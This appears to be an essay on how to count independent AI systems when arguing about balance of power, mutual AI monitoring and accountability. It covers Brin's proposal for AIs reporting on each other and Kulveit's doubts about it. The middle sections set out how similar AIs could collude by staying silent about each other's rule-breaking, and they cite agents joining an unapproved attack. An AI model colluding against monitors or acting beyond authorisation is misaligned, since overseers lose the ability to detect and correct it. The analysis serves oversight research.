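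Common ownership removes some checks even if the models' errors stay independent. If SpaceX instructed Grok to ignore a fault in Composer, or trained both models to favour the company's interests, their separate weights would not protect against this. An owner can also remove differences between its models over time by training one on the other's answers. Separately trained models from one laboratory may already behave alike.

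Separate ownership doesn't guarantee that decisions will differ. Kim and colleagues simulated a labour market in which up to 20 firms used language models to rank applicants, and each firm interviewed its top quarter. If 20 firms had ranked people at random and independently, only 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview from any of them. When each firm picked a language model at random, about 20% received none. Some of those applicants may have been a poor match for the job, which every competent model should notice. But when one model wrongly rejects an applicant, the other firms offer far fewer second chances than they would if they decided independently.

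Legal responsibility requires yet another way of counting. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) distinguish the "thin" question of which human is behind an AI's action from the "thick" question of which AIs form a stable unit with coherent goals. In their opening example, an AI agent tries to speed up a home internet connection by launching 17 copies of itself and consulting other companies' models. The home network ends up using a defence contractor's network without authorisation, and it is unclear which AI was responsible. The number of humans responsible could differ from the number of sets of goals, and neither need match the number of models or copies.

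Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, owned by humans and run by AIs. Each company would have a secure digital certificate, and the law would recognise only actions that carried it, so every recognised action could be traced to human owners. They also expect the companies to sort AIs by their goals, because an AI that needs resources would avoid sharing control of them with AIs that have different goals.

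The certificates would show who controls a company more reliably than what goals it pursues. Two companies could have different owners and certificates but be run by copies of one model with the same goals. They would be competitors on paper, but whether they behaved that way would depend on the AIs running them, and a register of certificates would not show whether they did.

### Setting AIs to watch one another

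In the WIRED essay *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, the astrophysicist and science-fiction writer David Brin argues for relying on such competition. He expects AIs to become too fast for humans to supervise directly, leaving only other AIs quick enough to catch one that lies or cheats. He therefore argues that people should have AIs compete and report on each other. In a later essay, Brin (2026) compares this to the way lawyers, businesses and scientists hold their rivals to account, and considers it the only method that has ever restrained powerful people.

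Brin recognises that the proposal requires AIs to be separate individuals. *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else* recommends that each have an address in the real world and what the novelist Vernor Vinge called a "true name". An AI with a lasting identity could build a reputation and lose it. Without one, an AI accused of cheating could vanish or claim that another copy was responsible.

In *The Pando Problem* (2025), Jan Kulveit doubts that AIs divide into individuals so neatly. Pando is a grove of about 47,000 aspen trunks in Utah that are genetically identical and share one root system. It is one organism or thousands, depending on the purpose of the count. An AI individual could similarly be a single conversation, a set of weights, or a family of models that a company keeps updating. It could also be a character, such as the assistant that a model has learned to play. Kulveit thinks developers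 could probably recreate such a character in another model by fine-tuning. If they did, a name registered to the original weights would not identify the character in the new model.

This matters because predictions from game theory depend on who the players are. Kulveit suggests holding a toothpick in each hand and trying to make the hands fence. A real fight is difficult because the mind controlling each hand knows what the other will do. AIs with similar training may have a weaker form of the same problem. If one AI expects another to reason as it does, it can treat its own choice as evidence of what the other will choose, and the two can coordinate without communicating.

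A small example shows how this could undermine mutual reporting. Suppose two AIs have each broken a rule and must decide whether to report the other. If both stay silent, each gets a payoff of 3. If both report, each gets 1. If only one reports, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. An AI that takes the other's choice as given does better by reporting, whatever the other does. But suppose it believes that the other will make the same choice as it does with probability $q$, whichever choice that is. Its expected payoff is then $3q$ from silence and

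$$q + 4(1-q) = 4-3q$$

from reporting. Silence is better if $q$ is above two thirds. Two copies of one model could easily pass that mark, and separate lineages with similar training might too. Giving the AIs different names would not change the calculation.

Kulveit offers the idea as an aid to intuition, not as a finding, and it is an open question whether real AIs reason this way about each other. The agents in *Worse Together* coordinated badly even when they could talk, which suggests that copies do not automatically act as one. But their users wanted different things, so the tests provide little evidence about AIs with a shared interest in hiding something. Tieman and Markou cite a more worrying case from 2026, in which hundreds of agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face that no operator had approved, and refusals were rare.

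Kulveit's doubts are a strong objection to using copies of one model as rivals, but a weaker one to using models from different developers, because nobody has shown that such models predict each other's choices well enough to collude. Researchers could test this by giving pairs of AIs a choice like the one above and measuring how often their choices match, within and between lineages. Brin's proposal would look much better if models from different lineages reliably reported each other.

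### Which count each balance-of-power argument needs

The argument that a single aligned AI is a single point of failure is about errors, so the relevant count is the effective number of AIs whose alignment can fail independently. Ownership matters less here, since one company could in principle keep a well-aligned backup. The number of lines of descent is only a rough upper estimate of this count, because separate lines can fail together, for example when a common teacher model passes the same flaw to several of them.

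Millidge's argument that other AIs could contain a rogue one requires that they not share its flaw, be unwilling to join it, have owners who will let them act, and have enough power between them. The Leinster–Cobbold index can account for differences in power if each system is weighted by its share of total computing power. If one of ten systems has 70% of the power and the other nine divide the rest equally, the effective number is 2 even when the ten have nothing in common.

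Brin's argument depends mainly on how many AIs have different aims, though they must also be able to notice one another's mistakes. Millidge's question of whether the future looks more like an oligopoly or a large population is also about the number of decision-makers. A million copies that reliably make the same choice would count as one decision-maker, while copies with conflicting instructions could count as many.

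If the concern is that a company or government could gain too much power, the relevant number is how many controllers there are, counting each owner once however many models it has. In the eight-model example, that number is five, one for each developer. It would fall to four if one developer bought another, even if every model gave the same answers as before.

Some of these arguments need models to be independent in more than one way at once, and counting each kind of independence separately can then mislead. Grok, Composer 2.5 and Kimi K2.5 have two controllers and, if Grok's origins are separate, two lines of descent. By either count, each model appears to have an outside check. But if Composer 2.5 developed a dangerous fault, neither of the other two would be independent of it in both respects, because Grok has the same owner and Kimi K2.5 might share the weakness through common descent.
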